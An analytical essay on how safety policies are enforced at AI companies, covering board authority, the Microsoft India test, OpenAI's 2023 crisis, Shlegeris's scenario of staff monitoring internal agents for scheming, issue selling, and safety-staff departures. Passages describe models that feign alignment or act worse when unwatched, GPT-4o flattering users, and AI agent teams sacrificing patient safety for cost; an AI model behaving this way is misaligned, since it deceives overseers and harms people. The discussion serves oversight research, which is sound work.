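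Leaders can also keep a safety officer but change the rule the officer applies. Greenblatt pointed out in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* that in May 2025 Anthropic relaxed a requirement for one of its security levels about a week before announcing that it had put that level's protections in place. The policy had required protection against employees who tried to steal model weights, but the change exempted employees with any access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic called the change minor. Greenblatt welcomed the protections but wasn't sure the change was small, because outsiders didn't know what fraction of employees it exempted. Even if Anthropic was right, an officer who strictly enforces a requirement has limited power when the company can lower it just before the deadline.

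Meta and xAI have published less about who decides. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, a leadership team reviews a model's remaining risks and then approves the model, asks for more testing or requires more safeguards. The framework doesn't name the team's members. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so he could soon replace a board that overruled him on a launch. xAI's framework of August 2025 assigns particular risks to "risk owners" but doesn't explicitly give them a veto over releases. Both frameworks give some information about which dangers the company will look for, but very little about who could block a release.

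### The test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models in advance. In June 2024, Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without waiting for the board's approval. His source was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee.

A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he said the company had looked further and found that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. He said the safety board hadn't reviewed these tests beforehand but approved them later. The article was therefore right on the main point, though there is no good evidence that the tests hurt anyone.

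The episode still shows how a company can bypass a review body without openly defying it. The Deployment Safety Board didn't run Microsoft's servers. It could review only what the product teams brought to it, and nothing physically prevented a team from starting a test before the board reviewed it. By the time the board considered the Indian tests, refusing approval would have meant declaring that one of its two parent companies had broken the rules. A technical lock might have worked better, such as one that kept a new model from answering the public until two named people had entered their approval, but few published frameworks include measures this practical.

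On this evidence, the third premise is roughly right, except that somebody at each of these companies can require a safety measure. That is usually an executive or a director, and safety staff depend on that person's agreement. If the executives don't prioritise safety, only the board has the formal power inside the company to make them.

### November 2023

OpenAI's board used that power once. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors removed Altman as chief executive: Ilya Sutskever and three directors from outside the company, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. A non-profit organisation controlled the business at the time, and its directors had a legal duty to its mission and none to maximise profit. Investors had no votes on the board.

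Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. Within a few days, more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Investors pressed for the same thing. On the night of 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had voted to remove him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

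Nobody seriously disputed that the directors could dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make employees stay or investors put in more money. Most of OpenAI's value lay in its staff's knowledge and the computing power that Microsoft supplied, and both could have moved to another company within weeks. Many employees also had a lot of money at stake, because OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors could have held out and kept control of OpenAI, but with hardly any staff left. Toner, who was prepared to consider this, reportedly told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. That may have been a correct reading of the mission, but it would not have reassured the staff.

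The directors said they removed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with them, so it would be a mistake to treat the outcome as a decision to put safety second. According to OpenAI's summary in March 2024, a law firm it hired to investigate concluded that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Toner has since said that Altman did not tell the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund and gave it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

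Toner's second complaint connects Altman's dismissal to the board's authority over releases. Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Altman had told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4. When Toner asked for the paperwork, she found that it had approved only one. The directors also learned about the Indian test from an employee, who stopped one of them in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had mentioned it. This was cause for alarm even if the directors didn't think GPT-4 was dangerous, because a board can't use its power over releases if it doesn't know what the company has released.

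The directors probably made their position worse by explaining so little. Employees heard one vague sentence about candour and had no way to weigh it against Altman's popularity and their own shares. If the directors had documented their complaints, told senior staff about them and found a successor in advance, they might have kept enough support to keep their seats, but by acting in secret they had also stopped Altman from organising against them before the vote.

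Dismissing a popular chief executive is also much more drastic than delaying a model. Hardly anyone would resign over a six-week postponement, and Microsoft wouldn't have offered 770 people jobs because of one. So the failure in 2023 is only weak evidence that a board committee would fail to block a release. But a chief executive who badly wants a launch can threaten to leave if the board blocks it, and the directors would then have to consider whether staff would leave too, as most OpenAI employees threatened to do in November 2023.

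### Ten concerned employees

Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* describes a company where ten employees are really worried about a catastrophe from misaligned AI but have no formal authority to require safety measures. The company's leaders occasionally talk about the risks of AGI but don't take misalignment very seriously, least of all the possibility of scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while it works towards something else. Such a company is a version of the rushed unreasonable developer.

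The ten employees have no veto, and they have little goodwill, which they must use carefully. But Shlegeris imagines the company as a "do-ocracy", where people who want something done can mostly do it themselves. The ten keep this freedom only as long as it is easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them.

This limits the safety measures they can introduce in two ways. The measures have to use few resources, and Shlegeris sometimes imagines the team having 3% of the company's compute. They also have to be very easy for other people to comply with, though the ten can build something as complicated as they like if they handle all the complications themselves. Suppose they want to know whether the company's internal AI agents are misusing their access to its code. If they ask every engineer to fill in a form before starting an agent, the engineers will complain and the company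 will drop the form within a month. If the ten read the agents' logs afterwards instead, nobody else has to change anything.

Introducing safety measures is only one of the jobs Shlegeris gives the ten. They could also collect concrete evidence of danger, which might make the leaders care more, or do research towards a model that people could trust with more decisions. A commenter on the post objected that an irresponsible company might stop the ten from publishing their evidence, or from doing the research behind it at all, and might also refuse to believe similar research from outsiders.

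In this scenario, the kind of outside help needed depends on how far ahead the irresponsible company is. If it is well ahead of everyone, more careful companies should perhaps spend less effort on making their own products safe and more on research that the leader could adopt. If it is one of several companies at about the same level, the ten employees should concentrate on keeping it from causing a disaster, and people at the other companies can do the research that benefits everyone.

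### How much could the ten do?

Several readers thought Shlegeris had given the ten people far too much, including too much compute. One commenter explained that a company like this might have about 1,000 researchers, so ten people would be 1% of the researchers and might expect about 1% of the compute. The commenter had persuaded Shlegeris to raise this to 3% because some of what the ten wanted would be easy to justify on other grounds, such as monitoring how staff use the models or training a model to forecast well. The commenter is probably Ryan Greenblatt, since Shlegeris credits many of the post's ideas to conversations with him.

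Rohin Shah started from the same 1% and lowered it to about 0.3%. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes him as head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, so he has more experience than most people of getting safety measures into a large company. He argued that a safety team needs less compute than a team making models more capable. He also argued that its work is presumably less useful to the company than what other researchers are doing, because otherwise they would already be doing it.

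At a company that spends $10 billion a year on compute, the estimates of 3%, 1% and 0.3% come to $300 million, $100 million and $30 million. Another commenter suggested multiplying a laboratory's compute spending by 3% and asking whether a company in a hurry would give that much to people working on a problem it didn't care about. That seems unlikely, but Shah didn't think this mattered much, because he believed a team could do useful safety work with 0.3%.

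His main objection was that there were "approximately zero useful things" that don't make anyone's workflow harder. He also thought Shlegeris was greatly underestimating how complicated a company's production systems are. A commenter who agreed with him said that engineers usually get something to the point where it only just works and then move on to the next task, so anyone who wants to change it later has to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it.

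On this view, the ten employees' log reader requires more from other teams than it appears to. Somebody has to give the ten access to the logs. Each team may record its agents' actions in a different format, and some may not record them at all. When a team updates its software, the log reader stops working and the ten have to ask for help again. Each request takes an afternoon at most, but the people who receive it have deadlines, and the ten can't order them to reply.

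Shah accepted one partial exception, close to this example. He could imagine the ten monitoring the company's internal use of AI after the fact, so that nobody had to wait for a check. Some people's work would still become harder, but probably not by much, and the ten could combine the monitoring with analyses that the company wanted. Another commenter similarly suggested favouring safety measures that improve the main product, for instance by catching jailbreaks.

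The participants also disagreed about why information would be hard to get. One commenter feared that a company might deliberately keep its teams apart, so the safety team would have to find someone in each risky project to do its checking. The company might also stop hiring people who worry about misalignment because it had decided they only cause trouble, or do its most advanced work in a small trusted group that the ten knew nothing about.

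Shah thought that the first of these fears overestimated how much companies plan. In his experience, poor information flow is the default in any fast-moving organisation with more than 1,000 people, and a company has to work hard just to make it bad instead of terrible. He allowed that he might be relying too much on his time at Google, but he was willing to bet that most employees of Anthropic and OpenAI would agree. The product managers who knew of no responsible AI team at their own companies give his view some support. This is bad news for the ten, because a sympathetic executive could end secrecy with an order but can't make a large company well organised that way.

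Shlegeris replied that Shah was generalising too much from Google, whose production systems are more complicated than most. Shlegeris was also thinking mainly of AI that the company uses internally, where a change is less likely to affect customers. But he agreed that at least some of the ten would need "serious hustle and political savvy", which he considered unusual among people who work on AI safety. Shah had made a similar point when he wrote that ten people chosen at random from the field probably wouldn't accomplish much.

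By the end, the two of them disagreed more about how many employees could do the work than about what ten could do. Shlegeris's claim was modest. He wrote that ten such people are much better than none, and that they could substantially reduce the danger if they were very thoughtful about it. He gave no estimate, and nobody has tested the claim. It seems plausible mainly because the alternative is so bad. At a company where nobody reads the agents' logs, even a clumsy log reader would provide the first chance to notice that something had gone wrong. To stop the problem, though, the ten would still need someone with authority over releases to listen to them.

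Shah has described a related choice in his own team's work about how much time to spend networking and building influence so that safety measures end up in real products. He borrows a distinction between king power, the ability to get other people to do things, and wizard power, the ability to do them yourself through skill. His team, he writes, "tends to seek wizard power rather than king power". This makes sense at a company whose leaders are willing to use what the team builds. The ten people in Shlegeris's scenario would need wizard power too, but most of Shah's objections to the scenario are about tasks that would also require a little king power.

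### A safety lead for teams of AI agents

When a group shares work, each member may assume that someone else is responsible for safety, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving one member explicit authority would help. The study used teams made up entirely of AI agents, each running on one of Anthropic's Claude models.

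In one task, a project-manager agent and eight coding agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it couldn't do both. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients. At $4,000 for each patient treated and $500 for each one sent home, the average cost would be at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between safety and cost, and teams usually chose less safety than a single agent building the whole program. With the most capable model, teams caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent did.

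The researchers then tested two changes to the teams. In some teams, the project manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole program. In others, the manager made one coding agent the safety lead, with the power to change any file, whoever had written it. The table gives the average gains over an ordinary team across five models.

| Change to the team | Extra sepsis cases caught | Extra cases after allowing for testing, noticing and fixing |
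|---|---|---|
| Safety document | 15 percentage points | 14 |
| Safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Both | 32 | 12 |

The last column adjusts for whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. Most of the safety lead's advantage then disappears, which suggests that the lead helped mainly by making sure someone did these things. The document's effect hardly changes, so the document probably worked by making each agent more cautious about its own part of the program. Having agents review each other's code didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety.

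The safety lead's advantage over the document was less clear in a second task, in which the agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Either change alone helped inconsistently, and combining them worked most reliably.

This is limited evidence about companies, because the agents had no careers, shares or launch bonuses. The project manager appointed a safety lead because Srinivasan and colleagues had instructed it to. They also designed the teams to cooperate, so the lead didn't have to defend its authority against a colleague who wanted to launch.

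## What persuades engineering leaders

Most safety staff can't order anyone to use a framework, so they have to persuade the people who can. The fourth premise is that persuasion mainly gets leaders to adopt the parts of a framework that take few resources. But a leader may have good reasons for turning down a safety proposal, and then the refusal is weak evidence of indifference to safety.

### Good reasons for refusing

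Suppose a safety researcher asks an engineering director to add a new filter to a model before launch. The filter has worked well on a small research model, but the director knows that methods sometimes fail on larger models, and that this one could slow the service or break when another team changes its code. She also can't adopt every proposal that sounds sensible, because she hears a lot of them and each one she accepts needs engineers to maintain it and adds computing costs.

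She will also struggle to measure the benefit. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies, between February and July 2023. Many said that product leaders saw the harms they raised as hypothetical. One contrasted the case for ethics work with a proposal that "can contribute 20% to our main goal metric". Even when a team changed a product on the ethics workers' advice, the workers couldn't easily show what harm the change had prevented.

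The filter may also block harmless uses. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and the filter catches 95% of these but wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others. Ten million requests will include 100 dangerous ones. The filter will stop 95 of them, along with about 50,000 harmless requests, or more than 500 for every dangerous one. The filter could still be worthwhile if one of the 95 might have led to a chemical attack, but a director who hesitates to adopt it isn't necessarily careless.

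Finally, an engineering leader may think that releasing the model early will reveal its faults sooner. A few of the ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed also thought that companies needed to see how people used a new technology, since nobody could anticipate every problem with it. One approved of marketing a product as very experimental, partly because this made it easier to release.

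The argument for early release is good for faults that appear quickly and that the company can undo. It is much weaker for a model that hides its misbehaviour, or for one whose weights could be stolen, since nobody can recall a stolen copy. Early release also deserves no credit for revealing problems that staff already knew about. Some interviewees who worked on generative AI said their companies had known about certain problems that dominated the news after a launch, but had not made them a priority.

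Leaders also have less admirable reasons. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 people from 13 companies about what had led their employers to take responsible AI more seriously. One interviewee said executives may avoid a measure because they don't want to set a precedent that others will hold them to later.

One way to tell a real doubt from an excuse is to look at how the director treats other proposals. Companies often launch features without testing them at full scale, and can only guess at the benefits. If she accepts a guess for a feature but demands proof for a safeguard, the lack of proof probably isn't her main objection. Asking her what result would change her mind also helps, because someone with a genuine technical doubt can usually describe a test that would settle it.

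### The outside researcher's problem

The director's first objection is harder for researchers outside the company to answer. The company wants to know whether a method works on its newest model, and only the company can run that experiment. Outsiders can run useful experiments on models whose developers have published the weights. But these models are usually weaker than the best ones, and each company trains its models differently, so a director can always say that the result may not carry over.

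Alignment methods also face a lot of competition. Neural networks are so complicated that many theories fit some of the facts, and no alignment method is so clearly superior that every expert has to accept it. Without decisive evidence, a company will tend to use methods that its staff already understand, that suit its existing models and that appeal to its research leaders. Its own employees will also be promoting their ideas, so an outsider needs someone inside the company who is willing to use their influence to support an outsider's method.

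An alignment method can work and still be slightly annoying to use, which may delay its adoption even if a company notices that it is cheap and designed for the kind of model the company already builds. *Reshaping the AI Industry*, a post about getting AI researchers to take alignment seriously, imagines that somebody solves alignment tomorrow with a trick that adds 10% to the compute needed for training. It raises the possibility that leading companies would promise to use the trick as soon as their models became dangerous, and then misjudge when that was.

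### Selling an issue

Management researchers have studied this kind of persuasion for decades. In 1993 Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford named it "issue selling", meaning what people do to affect others' attention to an issue and their understanding of it. According to Psych Safety's *Selling Issues to Top Management*, they were writing about middle managers, two or three levels below the chief executive, who compete for top management's limited attention. They concentrated on how managers sell a problem rather than a solution. They offered propositions for other researchers to test, so their paper isn't itself evidence about what works.

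A later study, *Moves that matter* (Dutton, Ashford and colleagues, 2001), collected 82 accounts of issue selling. They came from 42 mid-level managers at a non-profit hospital, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization*. The managers thought it mattered how they packaged an issue, whom they involved and when they raised it. An AI safety researcher makes the same choices when she decides whether to call a fault a danger or a bug, which engineer to tell first, and whether to speak up during planning or the week before launch.

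The hospital study shows what managers believe makes a proposal succeed, and they could be wrong. A manager whose proposal succeeded may credit her timing when her boss already wanted to do it. In an earlier study, *Reading the wind* (1997), Dutton and colleagues asked middle managers what made them think the time was right to raise an issue. The two most common answers were top management's willingness to listen and a supportive culture. Safety staff whose leaders don't prioritise safety often lack both, so advice from people who had them may work less well for them.

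### Moral arguments and business arguments

An advocate can argue that a safety measure is right or that it is good for the company. Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (2019), in *The money or the morals?*, compared moral and economic arguments for acting on social issues such as poverty and the environment. They noted that employees tend to believe economic language works best, but argued that moral language is more effective. They counted an argument as successful if it got a manager to spend time, money or attention on the issue.

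There were four studies, which the American Psychological Association describes in *Advocating for social issues at work more likely to succeed linking morality* (2019).

| Participants | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 141 working adults | Recalled raising a social issue with management | Moral arguments did best when employees tied them to the organisation's values |
| 88 pairs of employees and managers | Employees described their arguments, and managers rated them and reported what the organisation did | The same |
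| 170 adults | Imagined being a supervisor and judged an employee's case for a green technology | Economic arguments did better than moral ones |
| 305 pairs of employees and managers | Recalled a real attempt and reported the resources and feelings involved | Moral arguments worked better when they fitted the organisation's values |

Managers are easier to recruit to a cause that fits their company's values. Rice Business' *How To Get Company Buy In For Your Cause* gives the example of a campaign for clean drinking water, which would recruit managers at a water utility more easily than managers at a paper mill. A moral argument for AI safety should have a similar advantage at OpenAI or Anthropic, whose stated missions are about making advanced AI go well for humanity.

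The third study counts against this advice. Mayer suggested that the participants, who were only imagining the situation, may have answered according to how they thought managers ought to decide. That could be true, but it was also the only study in which the researchers controlled the arguments. In the other three, employees chose their own, and an employee who knows that her manager cares about poverty is more likely to make a moral case to him. Her argument would then look effective even if he would have agreed to any argument. It is hard to say which to believe, because the surveys are closer to real life but the experiment is better at isolating a cause. The safest conclusion is that moral arguments work better than many employees expect when they fit the company's values, and that nobody has shown they work better than business arguments in general.

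Researchers also disagree about whether a moral argument that doesn't fit the company does any harm. Mayer thought it might backfire by drawing attention to how little the issue has to do with the company. According to the University of Groningen, Xu and co-authors found no condition in which moral appeals had a negative effect in their meta-analysis. Assertive wording weakened the appeals, and mentioning social norms strengthened them. Their research wasn't specifically about employees and managers, who have to keep working together after the argument.

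Mayer and colleagues attributed the effect of moral language to guilt. In an account from Michigan Ross, his business school, Mayer says that managers act because they expect to feel guilty if they do nothing. A manager could relieve that guilt with something as small as funding a pilot. The studies counted any commitment of time or money as a success and didn't measure whether managers gave up something they badly wanted, so the results are only weak evidence that a moral argument could delay a launch.

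### What has worked inside AI companies

Kate, a PhD student Ali and colleagues interviewed for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams. She described learning a team's jargon and presenting herself as someone who could help it make a better product. Dave found out whether one person on a team had a lot of influence, then worked with the team's manager and an engineer who knew the team to decide who needed to attend when he presented his results. Other ethics staff tried to get involved while a product was still an idea, or made their automated tests as easy to run as possible.

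The people Wang and colleagues interviewed also used blunter methods. All 16 mentioned fear of bad press as a major motive, and six said a ready list of other companies' public failures was useful. One called this the most effective thing they had done. Several said they needed both a number and a story about a particular user, and many of them had trouble producing the number. One reduced compliance paperwork for teams that could show they were doing responsible AI work, and was open about using paperwork to annoy the others. Another waited to make a fairness change until engineers were moving the product to new hardware.

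Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees found that three kinds of argument persuaded product teams: the law required a change, the change would improve the product, or the company was in a crisis. The legal argument was the strongest. One interviewee said that if a single lawyer calls something a legal requirement, "this will override any amount of executive disgruntlement". In a crisis, companies temporarily gave ethics staff much more control over the product. The product-quality argument was the one interviewees could use in an ordinary week. Some sincerely believed it, since a language model that invents facts or insults people is also a bad product.

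Ethics staff who used the three kinds of argument had much more success getting problems measured than getting them fixed. One team got a fairness measure built into the system its company used to compare versions of a product, but a member of the team said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". In another case, ethics staff wanted to stop a generative AI product from handling certain sensitive requests. The product team refused because it thought handling them was an exciting feature to sell, though it accepted more cautious settings elsewhere. This is close to what the fourth premise predicts.

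A possible exception is the "time-box", which one of Wang and colleagues' interviewees used. Teams were persuaded to postpone a launch, which is expensive, and work on responsible AI for a set number of weeks. But a team only had to show that it had tried, and it could launch when the time was up even if the problem remained. The fixed end date made the delay acceptable but much less useful as a safeguard.

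All of this evidence comes from the people doing the persuading. Only four of Wang and colleagues' 16 interviewees were managers or executives, and the study covered past successes, so it is a poor guide to how often the same tactics fail. Both studies took place in 2023 and mostly concerned fairness and similar problems, although an argument about product quality should apply well to alignment faults that customers can see.

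Advocates may also underestimate what leaders would accept. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff trimmed their requests because they expected product teams to refuse. One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees said of their own team, "We try not to be a gate. We try to be a steering wheel." People who never ask to be a gate can't find out whether their leaders would have agreed. Part of the reason the recorded successes required little from companies is therefore that advocates asked for little.

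### Changing researchers' minds

Many engineering leaders at AI companies are machine-learning researchers. *Reshaping the AI Industry* borrows a distinction from research on public opinion: persuasion means changing what someone believes, while framing means changing how much weight they give to existing beliefs. The post claims that persuasion works badly on people who know a subject well and that framing works better. If this is right, telling a research director that AI might be catastrophic will achieve little, because she has already heard the argument and rejected it. It would be better to start from something that already bothers her, such as a model that behaves unpredictably when its inputs differ from its training data.

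There is a little direct evidence. Vael Gates, then at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about risks from advanced AI in 2022. Later that year, Gates and Collin Burns showed 28 machine-learning researchers some introductory readings on AI safety. The researchers preferred technical pieces by people in their own field to more philosophical ones. This small pilot study measured what researchers liked, which may not be what would change their work.

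Larger surveys suggest that many researchers don't need persuading that safety matters. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and about 70% thought safety research should get more priority. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least worried about catastrophic risks were also the least familiar with basic AI safety ideas. Learning about these ideas might make people worry, or worried people might read more about them. Either way, a director can agree that the field should do more safety research and still refuse to delay her own product.

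Seeing a model misbehave should persuade leaders more than reading that it might. One interviewee told Ahlawat and colleagues that preventing harm doesn't get priority "until executives truly see the damage". In April 2025 some expert testers told OpenAI that a new version of GPT-4o, one of its main models at the time, felt slightly off. They hadn't quantified this concern, while the measured results were good and users in a trial seemed to like the model, so OpenAI launched it. Within days people were posting examples of the model flattering them and praising terrible ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update.

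OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that a demonstration can persuade leaders before the public sees anything. The tests included a comparison with the previous version, which is easier for an engineering leader to act on than a tester's unease. Public scrutiny at the time may also have influenced the decision.

### One requirement, three pitches

Linden, an invented company, sells an AI agent that writes and runs code on its customers' computers. When safety conflicts with a launch, its leaders usually choose the launch. A safety researcher wants them to require an evaluation before every release, with three checks and a rule about what happens afterwards.

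- The honesty check tests whether the agent tells users the truth about what it has done.
- The boundary check tests whether it changes files that nobody asked it to touch.
- The hidden-behaviour check tests whether it acts worse when it has reason to think nobody is watching.
- Under the hold rule, Linden can't launch a model that fails a check until engineers have fixed the fault.

She could argue that Linden has a moral duty to know what it is releasing, because it says its mission is to build software people can trust. This argument covers all three checks, because the duty applies to people who aren't customers and to harms that nobody would notice. But it doesn't specify how many staff the evaluation should get. Linden's leaders could sincerely agree and then give her one engineer, which would be enough for the honesty and boundary checks and a brief attempt at the third. They would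 probably turn the hold rule into a promise to take the results seriously.

An argument from product quality will make the product manager enthusiastic about the honesty check, since customers hate an agent that claims to have finished work it hasn't done. They will keep the boundary check only where it concerns customers' own files, and will drop the hidden-behaviour check because no customer has asked for it. The product manager will treat any faults like other bugs and put them on the list for the next update.

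The pitch based on avoided losses needs figures. If the agent wrecks a customer's systems, Linden will lose $50 million in compensation and cancelled contracts. The boundary check costs $200,000 per release and cuts the risk of this from 4% to 1%, which saves an expected $1.5 million. The honesty check also pays for itself by preventing cancellations.

The hidden-behaviour check costs $2 million. The researcher's best guess is that each release has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $20 billion disaster, and that the check would prevent a quarter of such disasters. On those figures, the check is worth $5 million to the world. But Linden can't lose more than the $4 billion it is worth, so the check saves the company an expected $1 million, half of what it costs. Nobody can verify the one in 1,000 estimate, and if the finance director thinks one in 10,000 is more realistic, the expected saving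 falls to $100,000.

The avoided-loss argument can even count against the hold rule. Suppose the boundary check finds a fault that leaves a 20% chance of the $50 million accident, an expected loss of $10 million. Holding the launch for the three-week repair would cost $5 million a week, or $15 million in total, so on these figures Linden should launch with the fault.

| Part of the requirement | Moral duty | Product quality | Avoided loss |
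|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty check | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Boundary check | Survives | Survives for customers' files | Survives |
| Hidden-behaviour check | Survives as a small pilot | Dropped | Dropped |
| Hold rule | Becomes a promise | Becomes a fix in the next update | Depends on the cost of delay |

A sensible advocate would use each of the three pitches on different people. She would probably get properly funded honesty and boundary checks, but only a token version of the third. The hold rule is the hardest part to win because only it would stop Linden's leaders from deciding each case as they like. Her best chance of winning it may be to make repairs faster. If engineers could fix the fault in less than two weeks, holding the launch would cost under $10 million, and the avoided-loss argument would favour holding.

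### Whether small wins grow

The main objection to relying on business arguments is that they persuade companies to adopt only profitable measures, and to keep them only while they remain profitable. If Linden buys insurance against wrecking its customers' systems, it loses most of the $1.5 million saving from the boundary check, although its customers are in just as much danger. Unless the insurer requires the check, Linden could then use the researcher's own reasoning to justify dropping it.

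The interviews strongly support this objection. A product manager who worked on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that when there was no legal risk and the work would significantly hurt the product, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road". Some teams that justified themselves through legal compliance found that compliance took over their goals, leaving little room for explaining models' decisions to users. Projects that would help only a small group of users were hard to justify to leaders who judged work by how many users it reached.

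Business support also depends on business conditions. Several of Wang and colleagues' interviewees had more resources for responsible AI when the market was good and fewer when their companies stopped hiring. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees said that such teams' work "really can be wiped out overnight", and several others lost their jobs before or after their interviews. A moral argument isn't obviously safer, since an executive can lose interest in a cause or leave, but it doesn't give the company a reason to stop when the work stops saving money.

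Defenders of starting small argue that a modest practice builds the habits, tools and allies that make a bigger one possible. Ahlawat and colleagues found a company where ethics reviews were optional at first, and staff had to go round "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to take part. By the time leaders made the reviews compulsory, the ethics staff had learned how to run them and product teams had got used to them. At another company, an engineer wrote a tool to distinguish kinds of sensitive content during high-risk periods such as elections, and it grew into a broader project. Wang and colleagues heard that even resistant coworkers could warm to someone who had been a thoughtful and reliable collaborator for a while.

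These cases are decent evidence that small practices can spread and last, but much weaker evidence that they grow into ones that require the company to give up something it wants. The optional reviews became compulsory with support from leadership, which safety staff lack at a company that doesn't prioritise safety. Compulsory reviews can also leave the final decision with the same people. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures joined a major launch and heard that the team had three months before shipping and that "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

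Adopting a small practice can even make a company less likely to adopt a larger one. Wang and colleagues point out that relying on what has worked under companies' existing incentives may treat the symptoms and not the cause. A director who has already paid for two checks at Linden may feel that she has done her part, and she can mention them to anyone who asks about the third. But the boundary check will leave Linden with test computers, trained staff and a record of faults, which would make the hidden-behaviour check cheaper to add. Which effect is stronger probably varies by company, and nobody seems to have measured it.

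Ahlawat and colleagues suggest that once a company has built a fairness test into its development system, staff could record what share of product updates fail the test but get approved anyway. If that share falls over the years, the testing habit is probably starting to constrain the company. If it stays high while the number of tests rises, advocates have persuaded their leaders to measure more problems but not to fix them.

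## When safety staff leave

Safety staff who can neither order nor persuade a company to use a framework can still resign. According to the fifth premise, resigning seldom changes the decision they objected to. Resignations from AI companies often make headlines, but a company can get a week of bad press without delaying a launch, so testing the premise requires looking at what each company did next.

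### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. He used loyalty to mean an attachment that makes people put off leaving, which gives voice more time to work.

Exit can strengthen voice. Managers have more reason to listen to someone who might leave, and outsiders may believe a researcher more readily once she has given up her salary to speak. But exit can also remove the people who complain. One of Hirschman's examples was the Nigerian railway, which served its customers badly even though they could switch to lorries. The government covered the railway's losses, so losing customers did it little harm, and the first to leave were those who would have complained the loudest. Hirschman concluded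 that competition can benefit a lazy monopoly by drawing away its most demanding customers.

When a safety researcher resigns, leaders who saw her mainly as a source of delays lose a skilled employee, but her objections end too, and her replacement will probably object less. Threats to resign work much better when a company can't do without the people making them. In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave and got their chief executive back within days. There have never been enough safety staff to make a comparable threat over a framework.

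Staying also has risks, which Hirschman illustrated with American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but kept their posts. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, whose objections everyone expected and could therefore ignore. An official could also justify staying however bad the policy became, because a worse policy seemed to make his presence more necessary.

A researcher who thinks her company might cause a catastrophe will be in just as much danger after she resigns, unlike a customer who switches from rail to lorries and is no longer affected by how the railway is run. Hirschman made this point about public goods and harms in general, and it probably helps to explain why so many people who leave AI companies keep criticising them.

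### Dismissals and disputed departures

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led Google's ethical AI team. In late 2020, Google told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for doing so and said that if Google didn't meet them, she would agree a leaving date. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru said she hadn't resigned and that Google had fired her. Mitchell then searched her own work messages for evidence of how managers had treated Gebru. In February 2021, Google dismissed Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

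Google promised to clarify how it reviewed research papers and to handle sensitive departures differently. The two departures changed some of its procedures, but it kept building much larger language models, which Gebru's paper had questioned.

OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in autumn 2026 bears more directly on alignment frameworks, because they worked on alignment research and on outside checks of OpenAI's models. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the research organisation OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack independently. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. Forlini (2026) sets out both sides in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

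OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff hadn't acted on her request to remove it. In a joint letter, which Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* summarises, the three wrote that board members and senior executives had known about their contact with outsiders. They also denied leaking information to the press about how hard OpenAI's newer models were to monitor.

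OpenAI answered that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It also said it had found a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the letter, but didn't say publicly what this was. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because a company may have legal reasons for not describing an employee's misconduct, but a company with no good reason for the dismissals would say much the same thing.

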